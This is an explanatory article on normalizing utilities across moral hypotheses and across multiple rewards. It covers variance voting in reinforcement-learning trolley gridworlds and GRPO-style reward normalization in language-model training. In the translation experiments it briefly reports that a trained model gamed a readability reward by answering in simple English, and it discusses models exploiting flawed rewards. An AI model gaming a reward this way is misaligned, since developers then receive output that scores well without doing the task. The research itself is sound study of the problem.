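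Armstrong considered replacing credences with their square roots. With two hypotheses, using the square roots in both the random dictator policy and the final sum would restore the ratio of nine to one. But nine hypotheses with 10% credence each would then have a combined weight of 9 × √0.1 ≈ 2.85, while a single hypothesis with 90% credence would have a weight of √0.9 ≈ 0.95. If the nine gradually became identical and the agent merged them, their combined weight would suddenly drop by two thirds. Armstrong was not sure how much of a problem double counting is.

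Random dictator normalization also allows manipulation if people can choose which policy to submit as their favorite, as a commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out. Suppose two people share a system and have the utilities of H1 and H2. The first could submit a policy worth 9 to themselves and −1,000 to the other person instead of submitting A. The second person's gap would grow from 50 to 550, while the first person's would grow only from 5 to 5.5, so the system would choose A over B. The system never carries out the harmful policy, so the first person loses nothing by submitting it.

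### Measuring variance over favored policies

An earlier comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested keeping the mean or variance but measuring it over the preferred policy of a randomly chosen theory. The reference distribution would consist of each theory's preferred policy, π₁, …, πₙ, weighted by credence in that theory. Duplicating options or adding senseless acts would not change it.

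With two hypotheses, this version of variance normalization does not count credence twice. The standard deviations are √(p₁p₂) × d₁ and √(p₁p₂) × d₂, and the shared factor cancels when the agent compares the hypotheses. But with many hypotheses, variance can count differences in credence too little. The table assumes that each hypothesis values its own favored policy at 1 and every other favored policy at 0:

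| Credences | Ratio of credences | Ratio of influence, random dictator gap | Ratio of influence, variance over favored policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 9 | 81 | 9 |
| 4% and 1%, with the rest spread over other hypotheses | 4 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

In the second row, the 1% hypothesis gets a good result only when the random dictator picks it. This happens so rarely that the standard deviation of its utility is small, so normalization scales its utility function up. The reference distribution also gives no weight to compromises that no hypothesis ranks first, so there is no limit to how many standard deviations from the mean their utilities can be.

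### Giving a dollar the same value everywhere

A reference distribution could also cover only tiny changes to the present. Suppose it has two equally weighted items, the world as it is and the same world with one more dollar for the agent to spend. If the extra dollar is worth *v* under a hypothesis, the standard deviation is *v*/2, so after variance normalization a dollar is worth two standard deviations under every hypothesis. This is the dollar yardstick from the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*.

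The commenter who proposed it answered Armstrong's objection about local properties by pointing out that most real decisions involve small changes. Extra dollars usually bring diminishing returns, so the value of one more dollar also limits the value of large sums.

The commenter suggested replacing the dollar with a small share of everything the agent owns, to avoid enormous weights for hypotheses on which money hardly matters. An enormous weight also seemed less worrying for a hypothesis with nothing to gain, since it should not require any of the agent's resources. But the hypothesis may still constrain the agent in other ways. If, under a rule against lying, a lie is a million times as bad as an extra dollar is good, normalization makes every lie as bad as losing a million dollars.

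Under this yardstick, a hypothesis loses weight as spending on it falls, so any imbalance grows. The commenter later traced this effect to a sign error. The original reasoning had assumed that a hypothesis would gain weight as spending on it fell, which would counteract any imbalance.

Suppose utility under each of two hypotheses is logarithmic in the money spent on it, and the agent's credences in them are 60% and 40%. If the agent starts with an even split of $100 and sets the weights from that split, the best split becomes $60 and $40. Resetting the weights from each new split changes the best one to $69 and $31, then $77 and $23, until nearly all the money goes to the likelier hypothesis. The commenter concluded that the yardstick still seemed sane for value learning, but not for moral uncertainty.

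The commenter also proposed scaling each hypothesis so that its best policy beats the policy the agent actually follows by one unit, but this proposal has the same error. If the agent follows H1's best policy, the gap for H1 is zero before scaling, so H1 gets infinite weight and the rule favors the policy the agent already follows. The same happens if the agent follows H2's best policy, even if H2 has only 10% credence.

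## Variance voting tested in agents that learn by trial and error

A reference distribution can also cover only the states that the agent visits. Ecoffet and Lehman took this approach in work they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. They built variance voting into artificial agents that used reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and error. In each state, the agent makes a move that takes it to a new state and earns a reward. Reinforcement learning normally uses one reward function, but here each value hypothesis had its own, and the agent had to find a compromise.

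### What a single move is worth

Philosophers had applied variance voting to options that directly settle how things turn out. A reinforcement learning agent makes many small moves, such as one step to the left, and most of them matter only because of what they lead to. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore define the utility of a move as the total reward that follows it on average. If Wᵢ(s, a, s′) is the reward on hypothesis *i* for making move *a* in state s and ending up in s′, then

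Qᵢ(s, a) = E[Wᵢ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γᵢWᵢ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γᵢ²Wᵢ(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …],

where s₀ = s, a₀ = *a* and E is the expected value. The discount factor γᵢ was 1 in all the experiments, so later rewards counted in full.

The later moves a₁, a₂ and so on are those of the compromise policy, not those that hypothesis *i* would recommend. This matters in one of the study's trolley problems, where the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track but must first lie to a guard who protects him. Under a utilitarian hypothesis, only the total harm matters. Under a deontological hypothesis, which judges acts by rules, the lie is mildly wrong and the push is seriously wrong. If the utilitarian values are calculated as if the push will follow, they strongly favor the lie. But the deontological hypothesis may then win the vote on the push, in which case the lie achieves nothing.

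Agents trained with ordinary Q-learning, which values each move as if the same hypothesis would control all later ones, often did this. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided it with a version of Sarsa, an algorithm that learns from the moves the agent actually makes. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) had already shown that an agent with several reward functions reaches the best overall policy if it learns values for each one with Sarsa, but not if it uses Q-learning.

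### Variance over visited states

Suppose there are *k* possible moves in each state. The agent computes the mean utility of the moves in a state,

μᵢ(s) = (1/k) Σₐ Qᵢ(s, a),

and then the variance within each state, averaged over the states it visits under the compromise policy:

σᵢ² = average over visited s of (1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))².

It makes the move with the highest score

Σᵢ pᵢ(Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε),

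where pᵢ is the credence in hypothesis *i* and ε is one millionth. This is the averaged form of broad normalization, with each decision weighted by how often the agent faces it.

Ecoffet and Lehman gave a small example in their conference talk:

| | Credence | Q, do nothing | Q, switch | σ | Vote, do nothing | Vote, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 20% | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| H2 | 80% | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

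Weighted by credence, the votes add up to −0.25 for doing nothing and 0.25 for switching, so the agent switches. In this state alone, the standard deviations are 1.5 and 0.5, both smaller than the average values of σ. Less than usual is at stake here on both hypotheses, so the votes are small.

### The training loop

The agent has to learn its utilities and its variances at the same time. It uses separate neural networks for each hypothesis, one to estimate Qᵢ and one to estimate σᵢ². The algorithm, Variance-Sarsa, works as follows:

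1. At the start of each episode, draw new credences at random.
2. Make the move with the highest score, or occasionally a random move. The probability of a random move starts at 10% and falls to zero.
3. For each hypothesis, adjust the estimate of Qᵢ(s, a) toward Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γᵢQᵢ(s′, a′), where a′ is the move the agent makes next.
4. Adjust the estimate of σᵢ² toward the variance of the Q-values in the current state. Since the agent does this in every state it visits, the estimate approaches the average.
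5. Repeat from step 2 until the episode ends, then start a new one.

The networks take the credences as input, so a designer can change the credences without retraining the agent. The variance estimates must also take the credences as input, because credences affect the agent's policy and therefore which states it visits. Changing the agent's credence in a hypothesis can therefore change that hypothesis's scale.

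### Deriving the formula from a voting budget

Ecoffet and Lehman justify this choice of variance with an argument about voting. Suppose an episode has *n* steps and each hypothesis has a budget of *nk* to spend on votes, where a vote of size V costs V². The votes must represent the hypothesis's true preferences, so they have the form

Vᵢ(s, a) = (Qᵢ(s, a) − βᵢ(s)) / αᵢ.

The number βᵢ(s) shifts the votes for all moves equally and cannot affect the result, so it should minimize the sum of the squared votes. It does this when it equals the mean, μᵢ(s).

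A smaller αᵢ makes every vote larger. To have as much influence as possible, the hypothesis should use up its whole budget:

Σₛ Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))² / αᵢ² = nk.

Solving for αᵢ² gives the variance within each state, averaged over the *n* states, so αᵢ equals σᵢ. A different budget would rescale every hypothesis's votes by the same factor.

The derivation depends on the quadratic cost. If a vote of size V cost |V| instead, the βᵢ(s) that minimizes cost would be the median, and αᵢ would be the mean absolute deviation from it, which is another of the methods that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compared. The derivation also assumes that the sequence of states is fixed, though in practice the votes determine where the agent goes. Ecoffet and Lehman call this assumption a strong simplification.

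Credence is applied only after this step, as a multiplier on the votes. If likelier hypotheses got bigger budgets instead, the result would depend on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses. With 60% credence in utilitarianism, 40% in deontology and a quadratic cost, budgets of 0.6 and 0.4 buy √0.6 ≈ 0.77 and √0.4 ≈ 0.63 votes, so utilitarianism wins. If the designer then splits deontology into two forms with 20% each, they buy 2√0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes together and win, although no preferences have changed.

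### The trolley experiments

Ecoffet and Lehman tested variance voting in gridworlds, which are small maps made of square tiles. A trolley moves one tile per step toward a group of people. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it diverts the trolley by standing on the switch when the trolley reaches a fork. The number of people at risk, X, varied between 1 and 10. They trained each variant once, for 10 million steps, and then recorded what the agent did for 300 credences and 300 values of X.

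The experiments compared variance voting with a rival method called Nash voting. Nash voting also gives each hypothesis a voting budget, but a separate learning agent for each hypothesis decides how to spend it and can vote tactically.

The results are qualitative. Ecoffet and Lehman ran each variant only once, and when training did not settle, they chose the plot they judged closest to the equilibrium. Variance voting was unstable only in the problem with the guard, where it oscillated around an equilibrium.

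Multiplying the deontological utilities by ten changed the decisions of an agent that maximized the plain credence-weighted sum, but not those of the agent that used variance voting. The variance-voting formula guarantees that rescaling has no effect on decisions, apart from the tiny effect of ε, so the test mainly confirmed that the training worked.

With more people at risk, the variance-voting agent switched at lower credences in utilitarianism. Under Nash voting, the hypothesis with the higher credence won however many people were at risk, because each hypothesis's voting agent spent its whole budget on its favorite move. Nash voting became somewhat sensitive to the stakes when each episode contained two trolley problems, because the voting agents then had reason to save some of their budget for the second.

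**Compromise.** Another problem offered three courses of action:

| | Push the large man | Switch (two people hit) | Do nothing (X people hit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is above 1, switching is not the best option under either hypothesis, but it can be a good compromise. Variance voting chose it when the credences were fairly close, and more often as X rose. Apart from minor artifacts, Nash voting never chose it.

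A one-step simplification shows why variance voting responds to stakes. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between switching, which harms one person, and doing nothing, which harms X. Let X be spread evenly between 1 and 10. (The trained agents faced a longer problem with four moves per step, so the numbers below are not experimental results.) The utilitarian stake is X − 1 and its standard deviation, averaged as above, is 2.6. The deontological stake is always 1 and its standard deviation is 0.5. At equal credence, the agent switches if

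(X − 1)/2.6 > 1/0.5,

which requires X to be above about 6. The sensitivity to stakes comes from averaging the variance across states, since narrow normalization would ignore how large X is.

In the same simplified three-way problem, when ten people are at risk, the agent chooses the compromise if its credence in utilitarianism is between 14% and 80%. The range narrows to between 57% and 80% when three people are at risk.

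### A doomsday option that nobody wants

In the last gridworld, the agent can also trigger a "doomsday" event that harms a large number of people:

| | Switch (one person hit) | Do nothing (X people hit) | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontological | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Both hypotheses rank doomsday last, and the agent never chose it. Yet adding it changed many decisions from switching to doing nothing.

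The one-step simplification shows how large the effect can be. With doomsday among the options, the utilitarian standard deviation rises from 2.6 to 140, a factor of 54, while the deontological one rises from 0.5 to 4.5, a factor of 9. The utilitarian hypothesis thus loses five sixths of its weight relative to the other. At equal credence, the agent now switches only if X is above about 32, rather than 6. For a given number of people at risk, it needs the following credence in utilitarianism to switch:

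| People at risk | Without doomsday | With doomsday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 37% | 78% |

If doomsday were worth −3,000 on the utilitarian hypothesis, the threshold at equal credence would rise to about 315 people. The hypothesis that assigns doomsday the lowest value loses the most influence over decisions that don't involve doomsday.

Deleting dominated options would remove doomsday, as it removed the rat experiments from Abdullah's choice. But Ecoffet and Lehman note that this fix has the same weakness, because a tiny credence in a hypothesis that favors doomsday would put that option back.

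They also mention counting only moves that the current policy takes, but leave this to future work. Taken literally, this rule would fail for the agents they trained, because those agents always make the same move in a given state, so the variance within every state would be zero.

Nash voting was immune to the doomsday option, but it has the flaws described above. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem may rule out a full solution without other undesirable effects. According to the theorem, a deterministic voting system that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant alternatives must be a dictatorship. Variance voting respects unanimous preferences in that, once learning has settled, the agent never makes a move if another is at least as good on every hypothesis and better on one in which it has some credence.

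Their version of the second condition is that adding an option should not make the agent switch from one existing option to another. An agent with a fixed reference distribution can satisfy this, because adding an option leaves its scales unchanged, but fixing the scales in advance has the drawbacks described earlier.

### When learning never settles

If the variances stay constant, each hypothesis has a constant weight, and the agent learns to maximize a weighted sum of rewards. Variance-Sarsa therefore converges if the variances do. The variances converged in the experiments, but Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example in which the variances cannot converge.

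The agent has equal credence in two hypotheses, H1 and H2, and first chooses whether to go left or right. Going left is worth 0 on H1 and 100 on H2, while going right is worth 100 on H1 and 0 on H2. The agent then makes a second choice, in which both hypotheses favor the same move. If it went left, the favored move is better by 4 on H1 and by 20 on H2; if it went right, the favored move is better by 20 on H1 and by 4 on H2.

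Suppose the agent currently goes left. The variance at the first choice is 50² = 2,500 on both hypotheses. At the second choice it is 2² = 4 on H1 and 10² = 100 on H2. The agent makes each choice once per episode, so the averages are

σ₁² = (2,500 + 4)/2 = 1,252 and σ₂² = (2,500 + 100)/2 = 1,300.

H1 has the smaller variance and so the greater weight. The score for going left is

0.5 × (−50)/√1,252 + 0.5 × 50/√1,300 ≈ −0.013,

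and the score for going right is 0.013. The agent starts going right. But now it makes the other second choice, where more is at stake on H1, so the variances trade places and the vote tips back to the left:

| Policy at the first choice | σ₁² | σ₂² | Score for left | Score for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1,252 | 1,300 | −0.013 | 0.013 |
| Always right | 1,300 | 1,252 | 0.013 | −0.013 |
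| Left half the time | 1,276 | 1,276 | 0 | 0 |

Whichever hypothesis wins the first vote, the agent ends up in a state where that hypothesis has more at stake, which reduces its weight. The hypotheses never disagree about the second choice, but that choice still causes the cycle. The cycle is possible only because votes affect which states the agent visits, and the budget derivation assumes they don't.

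With these numbers, the cycle occurs only if the credence in H1 is between about 49.5% and 50.5%. If the larger stake in the second choice were 100 instead of 20, the range would be 41% to 59%.

The last row of the table suggests that randomizing could solve this problem. If the agent goes left half the time, both hypotheses have the same variance, so the two moves tie and the agent has no incentive to change its policy. Ecoffet and Lehman outline an algorithm called Variance-PG that could find such randomized policies. Instead of always making the move with the highest score, the agent would store a probability for each move and raise the probabilities of high-scoring moves. They hypothesize that the algorithm would always reach a stable equilibrium if training were perfect, but they offer no proof or experiment.

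Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, exclude randomized policies, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman also argue against letting a lottery decide which hypothesis controls each move, because an agent that repeats the lottery often enough will eventually follow a very unlikely hypothesis that favors a catastrophe. This objection applies less to Variance-PG because, at equilibrium, it would randomize only among moves that tie for the highest score.

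Freezing the variances would also stop the cycle. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, normalize several rewards with frozen statistics when they train a medical language model. In the example, however, the frozen values would decide the outcome, because whichever way the agent was going when it froze them, it would go the other way forever.

### Follow-up work to 2026

Later researchers have mostly tried other ways of combining hypotheses rather than testing variance voting in more realistic settings. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, used the method closest to variance voting. They trained language models to judge actions by utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based standards, then divided each model's scores by their standard deviation. Because a representative set of actions is hard to choose, they used only the available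 options as the reference distribution. Under this narrow normalization, a choice between two options is decided by a majority vote among the three models.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, use all achievable policies as the reference, including randomized ones. Their version of the Borda rule scores a policy by the share of all policies that it beats on each hypothesis. Rescaling a hypothesis cannot affect these shares, and the reference stays the same while the agent learns. But doomsday still affects the scores. Suppose the agent faces the doomsday problem as a single choice and X is known. On the utilitarian hypothesis, switching beats an extra (X − 1)/299 of all policies compared with doing nothing. On the deontological hypothesis, doing nothing beats an extra tenth of all policies compared with switching. At equal credence, switching therefore scores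 higher only if X is above about 31. Without doomsday, switching and doing nothing would tie for any X above 1.

A different objection is that large utilities may carry real information. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, assume that hypotheses already share a scale and say that differences in magnitude cannot simply be "normalised away". They still want to stop an unlikely hypothesis from dominating. In their example, a firefighting robot must choose between two rooms:

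| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 99% | −1 | −2 |
| Deontological | 1% | −10,000 | −1,000 |

The weighted sums are about −101 for the left room and −12 for the right, so the 1% credence determines the choice. Szabo and colleagues propose ranking options by a credence-weighted median instead, or by a mean that leaves out the extremes. The median gives −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so the robot goes left.

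Others have changed the role of credences. Kolker and colleagues replace them with a ranking of moral theories. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, train an agent on feedback from a language model that rates actions from five moral perspectives. Their method departs from equal say by reducing the weight of perspectives that conflict with the rest.

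Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, let credences depend on the action as well as the hypothesis. A robot with little time to calculate might trust utilitarianism less when an action's consequences are hard to predict, so it can choose an action that every hypothesis ranks below another. Suppose action A is worth 10 under hypothesis H1 and 2 under H2, while B is worth 9 and 1. If the robot's credences in H1 and H2 are 10% and 90% for A but 50% each for B, then A scores 2.8 and B scores 5. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they argue that it is not necessarily a defect.

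## Equalizing several rewards when training language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often want several things from an answer, such as correctness, brevity and a particular format. They score each with its own reward and add the scores, so they face the same problem of scale as an agent with several value hypotheses. Since 2025, several research groups have dealt with this problem by dividing each reward by its standard deviation.

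The developer wants all of these rewards, so they are not rival hypotheses, and the weights on them express priorities rather than credences. The principle of equal say therefore gives no reason to treat them equally. The experiments show only whether equalizing them produces a better model.

### How GRPO scores an answer

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a reward R. Its "advantage" is

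A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An older method, PPO, needs a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves a lot of computation.

The advantage in GRPO is a z-score, so GRPO is a form of narrow variance normalization. Its reference distribution consists of the answers the model has just written to the prompt. With only two answers, it ignores how far apart their rewards are, as narrow methods always do when there are two options.

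Developers usually combine several rewards by adding them up and normalizing the sum, but this does not stop one reward from dominating. Suppose correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 within the group, and an independent style score has a standard deviation of 3. Their variances are 0.25 and 9, so style accounts for 9/9.25, or 97%, of the variance of the sum. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation shrinks both parts by the same factor, so style still accounts for 97%. If the developer normalizes each reward before adding, both have a variance of 1 and each accounts for half of the sum's variance.

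### Translations that were easy to read

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *MO-GRPO*. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. In the example, the correlation is 0.16 for correctness and 0.99 for style. Their method, MO-GRPO, normalizes each reward separately, which makes both correlations 0.71.

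They trained small language models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability. Readability scores vary more. Judging by the spreads they report for one of the models, Llama, readability would supply about 85% to 92% of the combined variance if the two rewards were uncorrelated. Llama's results were:

| | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the untrained model |
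|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The last column shows an evaluation by GPT-4o-mini, another language model, which was not used in training. Under GRPO, Llama learned to answer in simple English, which the readability formula scored at up to 0.99. The same thing happened with translation into Chinese. The share of Llama's outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under GRPO but fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO.

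Much of MO-GRPO's advantage came from limiting the damage done by a faulty reward. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output that wasn't Chinese, GRPO's win rate against the untrained model rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%.

In another of their tests, an agent chose among 50 options and received three rewards with different amounts of noise (standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1). GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. But on average, the three rewards ranked the options in the same order, so the extra variance of the noisiest reward was all noise. Normalization would have shrunk that reward just as much if its extra variance had come from real differences between the options.

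Equalizing can also stall training. In a test on following instructions, one reward favored long answers and the other favored answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's score on the first from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its score on the second from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right result when both rewards matter and they conflict. The sum of two normalized rewards with correlation *r* has variance 2 + 2*r*, so the rewards cancel out as *r* approaches −1.

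### GDPO and the easier reward

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalize each reward separately, then rescale the sums across the whole training batch. They argue that GRPO loses information. If the model writes two answers scored by two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives the better answer the same advantage whether it wins on one reward or on both. Before the final rescaling, GDPO gives it twice as much advantage for winning on both as for winning on one.

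They first trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, the results were:

| | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model did not learn the format at all. Dividing the summed reward by a single number doesn't change each reward's share within a group, but it does change how much each group counts. A likely explanation is that in some groups, the answers were about equally correct and differed only in format. GRPO scales these small differences up to match those in other groups. Without the scaling, groups with large differences in correctness outweigh them.

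In mathematics, Liu and colleagues gave one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). On problems from the AIME competition, their smallest model got 29.8% right before training and exceeded the limit 91.5% of the time. Training with GRPO cut the share of answers over the limit to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. With GDPO, 6.5% of answers exceeded the limit and accuracy was 29.4%.

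Even with equal variance, the model did not improve equally on the two rewards. Under both methods, it earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness later recovered under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps. For a larger model, reducing the weight on the length reward to three quarters or one half hardly changed how often answers exceeded the length limit.

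Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Under GDPO, this raised the larger model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, although overruns rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this condition, the developer no longer treats the two rewards as separate goals, since brevity has value only when the answer is correct.

GDPO's advantage is less clear in programming. When Liu and colleagues used three rewards, its pass rates were within one percentage point of GRPO's on all four benchmarks, though its code had somewhat fewer bugs. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained models of four sizes with seven rewards. The table shows the average share of programs that passed all tests across four benchmarks:

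| Parameters | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO clearly beat GRPO only at the largest size. CorrGRPO did best at every size, although it does not equalize the rewards. It divides their plain sum by a number that depends on how strongly they are correlated, so style would still supply 97% of the variance in the earlier example. CorrGRPO changes only how much each group counts, so its success suggests that the balance between prompts can matter as much as the balance between rewards.

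GDPO has also worked for image generation. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), training on either faithfulness to the prompt or visual appeal alone made the other worse, while training on both with GDPO raised faithfulness by 10.5% and appeal by 3.5%. This comparison does not separate the benefit of using both rewards from the benefit of normalizing them.

### Should anyone divide by the standard deviation?

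Suppose 15 of 16 answers are correct, and that correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the wrong answer scores −3.9 and each correct one scores 0.26. If the group is evenly split, the standard deviation is 0.5 and every answer scores 1 or −1. In general, with *k* correct answers out of G, the standard deviation is √[*k*(G − *k*)]/G, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes.

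*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. In the example, the same difference in reward counts about twice as much in the lopsided group. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

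Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups that carry little information. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) leaves out the division for this reason. With eight answers, a group with one success would get about 1.5 times the scaling of a group with four, though its mean depends on a single lucky answer. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related lower bound on the noise in training updates. If a prompt's standard deviation halves and nothing else changes, the lower bound on the variance of its update quadruples.

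Experimental evidence on dividing by the standard deviation is mixed. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Dr. GRPO, which removes this division, preserved accuracy in mathematics and made wrong answers much shorter. But Dr. GRPO also removes division by answer length, which is the paper's explanation for the growth in length, so the comparison cannot show the effect of removing the standard deviation alone.

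*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) isolates the scaling and defends it. With a single reward and three runs per method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached these accuracies:

| Divide by | Easier school problems | Harder school problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation for each prompt | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| One standard deviation for all prompts | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
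| Nothing | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

Whichever side is right, dropping the division does not stop one reward from dominating the others. Ichihara and colleagues show that the advantage has the same correlation with each reward under Dr. GRPO as under GRPO, so style would dominate correctness just as much.

### When equalizing does harm

Normalizing each reward separately extends the difficulty bias to comparisons between rewards. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct, and only one answer, a correct one, has the wrong format. That answer gets 1 for correctness and −3.9 for format, a total of −2.9. An incorrect answer with the right format gets −1 and 0.26, a total of −0.7. Training then discourages the correct answer with the wrong format more than the incorrect answers, even though the model has nearly mastered the format.

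*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this effect by giving each reward less weight as it approaches its maximum. The method multiplies each reward's normalized score by (1 − *s*)^γ, where *s* is the share of its possible range that the reward's average has reached and γ controls the strength of the discount. If γ = 1 and the whole batch looks like the group above, the factors are 0.5 for correctness and 0.06 for format. The correct answer with the wrong format now scores 0.26, and the wrong answers score −0.48.

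In mathematics, this method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons, though each setting had only one training run. Wang and colleagues caution that a reward far below its maximum may have little room for improvement in practice. The discount would then favor a goal the model cannot reach.

Adding rewards also dilutes the important ones. If a developer equalizes five uncorrelated rewards, one of which is for correctness, correctness supplies only a fifth of the variance, even if it matters far more than the others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes four attempts to train with GDPO or a variant, none of which beat the existing method. It attributes the first failure, which used five rewards, to dilution, and concludes that secondary rewards should count only when the answer is correct. One of the other runs crashed and another ran out of memory, so the failures are weak evidence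 against normalization itself.

Developers often give a secondary reward less weight by multiplying it by a small coefficient, and normalization can undo this. Suppose all answers in a group get the same main reward, and a secondary reward has a coefficient of 0.01. Only the secondary reward varies, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the coefficient, and the secondary reward affects training as if its coefficient were 1. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents received a small additional reward for predictions. Training collapsed at all three coefficients tried, which spanned a tenfold range, and final performance was 1% or less.

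Normalizing each reward separately cancels such coefficients in every group, so a developer who wants unequal weights has to apply them afterwards, as variance voting does with credences. Liu and colleagues do this, though their results on length show that even these weights may have little effect.

Xu and colleagues, who trained the medical model, tried a stricter kind of equality, continually adjusting the weights so that each reward contributed the same average amount to the total. Format scores rose quickly, so the rule shifted weight from format to reasoning. The model then got worse at following the format, and the weight on format rose again. This cycle resembles the one that moving scales can cause in gridworld agents, although the rule equalized average contributions rather than variances. On 100 difficult cases, doctors found 21 severe errors under this rule, compared with 9 under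 a scheme that put more weight on goals where the model was weak or its answers were risky.

### Whose answers set the scale?

GRPO's reference distribution changes with every update because it consists of the model's latest answers. The alternative is to set the scale once, using answers from the model before training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) did this with a single learned reward, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting model's answers. Xu and colleagues get their frozen statistics for each reward in the same way, and limit the resulting z-scores to between -5 and 5.

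*DCPO* (2025) uses a reference between these two, made up of all the answers the model has written to a prompt so far.

The three references drift apart as the model improves. Suppose 5% of answers have the right format at first, then 50%, and finally 95%, with equally many answers at each stage. The table shows how many standard deviations separate an answer with the right format from one without it:

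| Answers with the right format | Current answers | Starting model's answers | All answers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.0 |

Normalizing over the current model's answers gives every reward that varies a variance of 1, but the value of getting the format right falls and then rises again during training. Normalizing over the starting model's answers keeps that value constant, but the rewards soon stop having equal variance. When half the answers have the right format, the variance of the format reward is 5.3 times what it was at the start. If a second, uncorrelated reward still has a variance of 1, the format reward accounts for 84% of the variance of their sum. Normalizing over all the answers accumulated during training avoids the late rise in the value of correct format, because those answers still include the early failures.

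The references also differ when the model learns to exploit a flawed reward. If rewards are normalized within a group of 16 answers, no answer can score more than 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, however extreme its reward. Once every answer in the group exploits the flaw equally well, the reward stops varying and no longer affects training. Under a fixed reference, scores can grow without limit unless they are capped, as Xu and colleagues do.

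Ichihara and colleagues compared MO-GRPO on Japanese translation with a fixed scale, which used each reward's mean and standard deviation estimated once on texts from an earlier translation contest. Neither method led the model to exploit the readability reward, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They concluded that a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group.

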